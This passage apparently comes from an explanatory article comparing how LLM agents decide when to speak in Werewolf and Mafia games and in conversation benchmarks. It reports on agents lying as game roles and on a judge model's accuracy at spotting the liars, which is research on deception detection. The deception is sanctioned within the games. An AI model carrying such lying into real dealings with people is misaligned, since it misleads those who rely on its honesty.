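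A Werewolf can also use another player's silence as a pretext for accusing them. In a game described in *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), a human playing the only Werewolf cast suspicion on an innocent player who had said nothing in the first round. The next day, another player took up the accusation and called the silence "quite suspicious".

It is unclear whether free timing makes liars easier or harder to catch overall. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) ran 35 Mafia games in which GPT-4o agents played without fixed turns, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate on these transcripts than on those of 28 games between people. This may mean that the agents lied well, but the two sets of games may also have differed in other ways. To measure the effect of timing, the same agents would also need to play with fixed turns.

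### Is one number enough?

Tanaka and colleagues criticize both *Time to Talk* and Werewolf Arena's bidding for having the agent decide whether to speak before it has a candidate statement.

This is a real weakness, though the difference between the two methods is smaller than it sounds. The private reasoning behind a bid can include a plan, as it did when Ginger and Jackson both bid to defend Ginger. But the winner does not have to follow its plan, and the number alone does not show whether the agent had one. Adversarial Inner Thoughts also reduces each decision to one number. Its advantage is that the number rates a particular thought, although the agent still writes the message afterwards and may express a good thought badly.

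Bidding takes far fewer requests than Adversarial Inner Thoughts. If all seven players bid for a turn on the first day, Werewolf Arena makes eight requests, one for each bid and one for the winner's statement. Seven agents using Adversarial Inner Thoughts would make 29, because each would make four requests before deciding whether to speak, and the speaker would make a fifth.

Bidding also guarantees exactly one speaker. When each agent applies its own threshold, several may speak at once or none may speak. The designers then need extra rules, and those rules affect the results. In a tournament between different models, a shared threshold could also favour a model that tends to score its own thoughts highly. Bidding has a similar problem with models that bid high, but researchers can easily compare the bids to see which agents bid for a turn and how far each losing bid fell short.

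Researchers can learn more about an individual decision from the scores in Adversarial Inner Thoughts than from a bid. If an agent stays silent, they can read the thoughts it rejected and see whether it had nothing useful to say or judged a useful thought too risky. A bid of 0 would look the same in either case unless they also read the agent's private reasoning.

A combined system could have every agent draft a statement and then bid to deliver it. *Time to Talk* suggests something similar, in which the generator writes a candidate message before the scheduler decides whether to send it. This would address the main criticism while keeping a single winner, and the losing drafts would show what the group missed. It would require six more statements per turn on the first day. Agents might also bid too high for a statement because they had already written it, so researchers would need to compare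 their bids with and without drafts.

### Can models learn to stay silent?

All these systems rely on prompting, which may not be enough. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations from workplace meetings, the television series *Friends* and company earnings calls. The full collection has about 120,000 decision points, and the correct answer at each is whatever the participant did next in the transcript. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy when the participant spoke and its accuracy when the participant stayed silent, so guessing scores 50%.

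Without training, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on any of the three sources, 64% on the earnings calls. Most models spoke too readily, especially after someone mentioned them without addressing them. In the meetings, GPT-5.2 correctly stayed silent in 32% of those cases and the small Qwen3-8B in only 6%.

The same confusion may affect Werewolf Arena, where some of the players who bid 4 just after being mentioned may have been talked about rather than addressed. But agents there often bid 0 early in a debate, so models do not always try to speak. A graded scale may make it easier for them to hold back than a choice between speaking and silence.

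Training helped most of the models Bhagtani and colleagues tried it on. Mistral 7B improved by 23 percentage points on the meetings, from 49% to 72%. They call this the largest gain, but their results include one of almost 27 points for Qwen3-4B on the earnings calls. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b barely improved.

Three people who tried a sample from *Friends* scored between 60% and 66%, and some trained models did better on the show. This doesn't mean the models had better social judgement. In one example, Chandler urges Joey to work something out faster, and the correct answer for Joey is silence, because in the scene he only gasps. A person who expected Joey to reply would be marked wrong, even though that expectation is reasonable.

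*When2Speak* used artificial conversations between two to six people and an AI assistant. It counted false interruptions, where the assistant spoke when it should have stayed silent, separately from missed interventions, where it stayed silent when it should have spoken. Training changed the balance between these mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | False interruptions | Missed interventions |
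|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 13% |
| Learning from examples | 4% | 52% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 23% | 19% |

Learning from examples made the model so cautious that it missed half of its chances to help. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded good decisions and separately penalized interruptions, then made it speak more often. Designers can therefore adjust how talkative a model is, but they must decide whether it is worse to interrupt or to miss a chance to help.

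In Werewolf, how much a player loses by missing a chance to speak depends on the player's role and the state of the game. A Seer who is likely to die that night loses a lot, while a Werewolf whom nobody suspects may lose very little. *When2Speak* does not explore this kind of strategic timing.

Games could provide a more suitable training signal. As in the two-copy experiment suggested for bidding, researchers could send an agent's message in one copy of a game and withhold it in the other, then play both to the end many times. The difference in win rates would measure how much the message changed the agent's chance of winning. However, what a model learns under one speaking rule might not suit another. A model trained with a limit of four messages a day could learn to save them, and would then bid too low in Werewolf Arena, where speaking doesn't use up an allowance.
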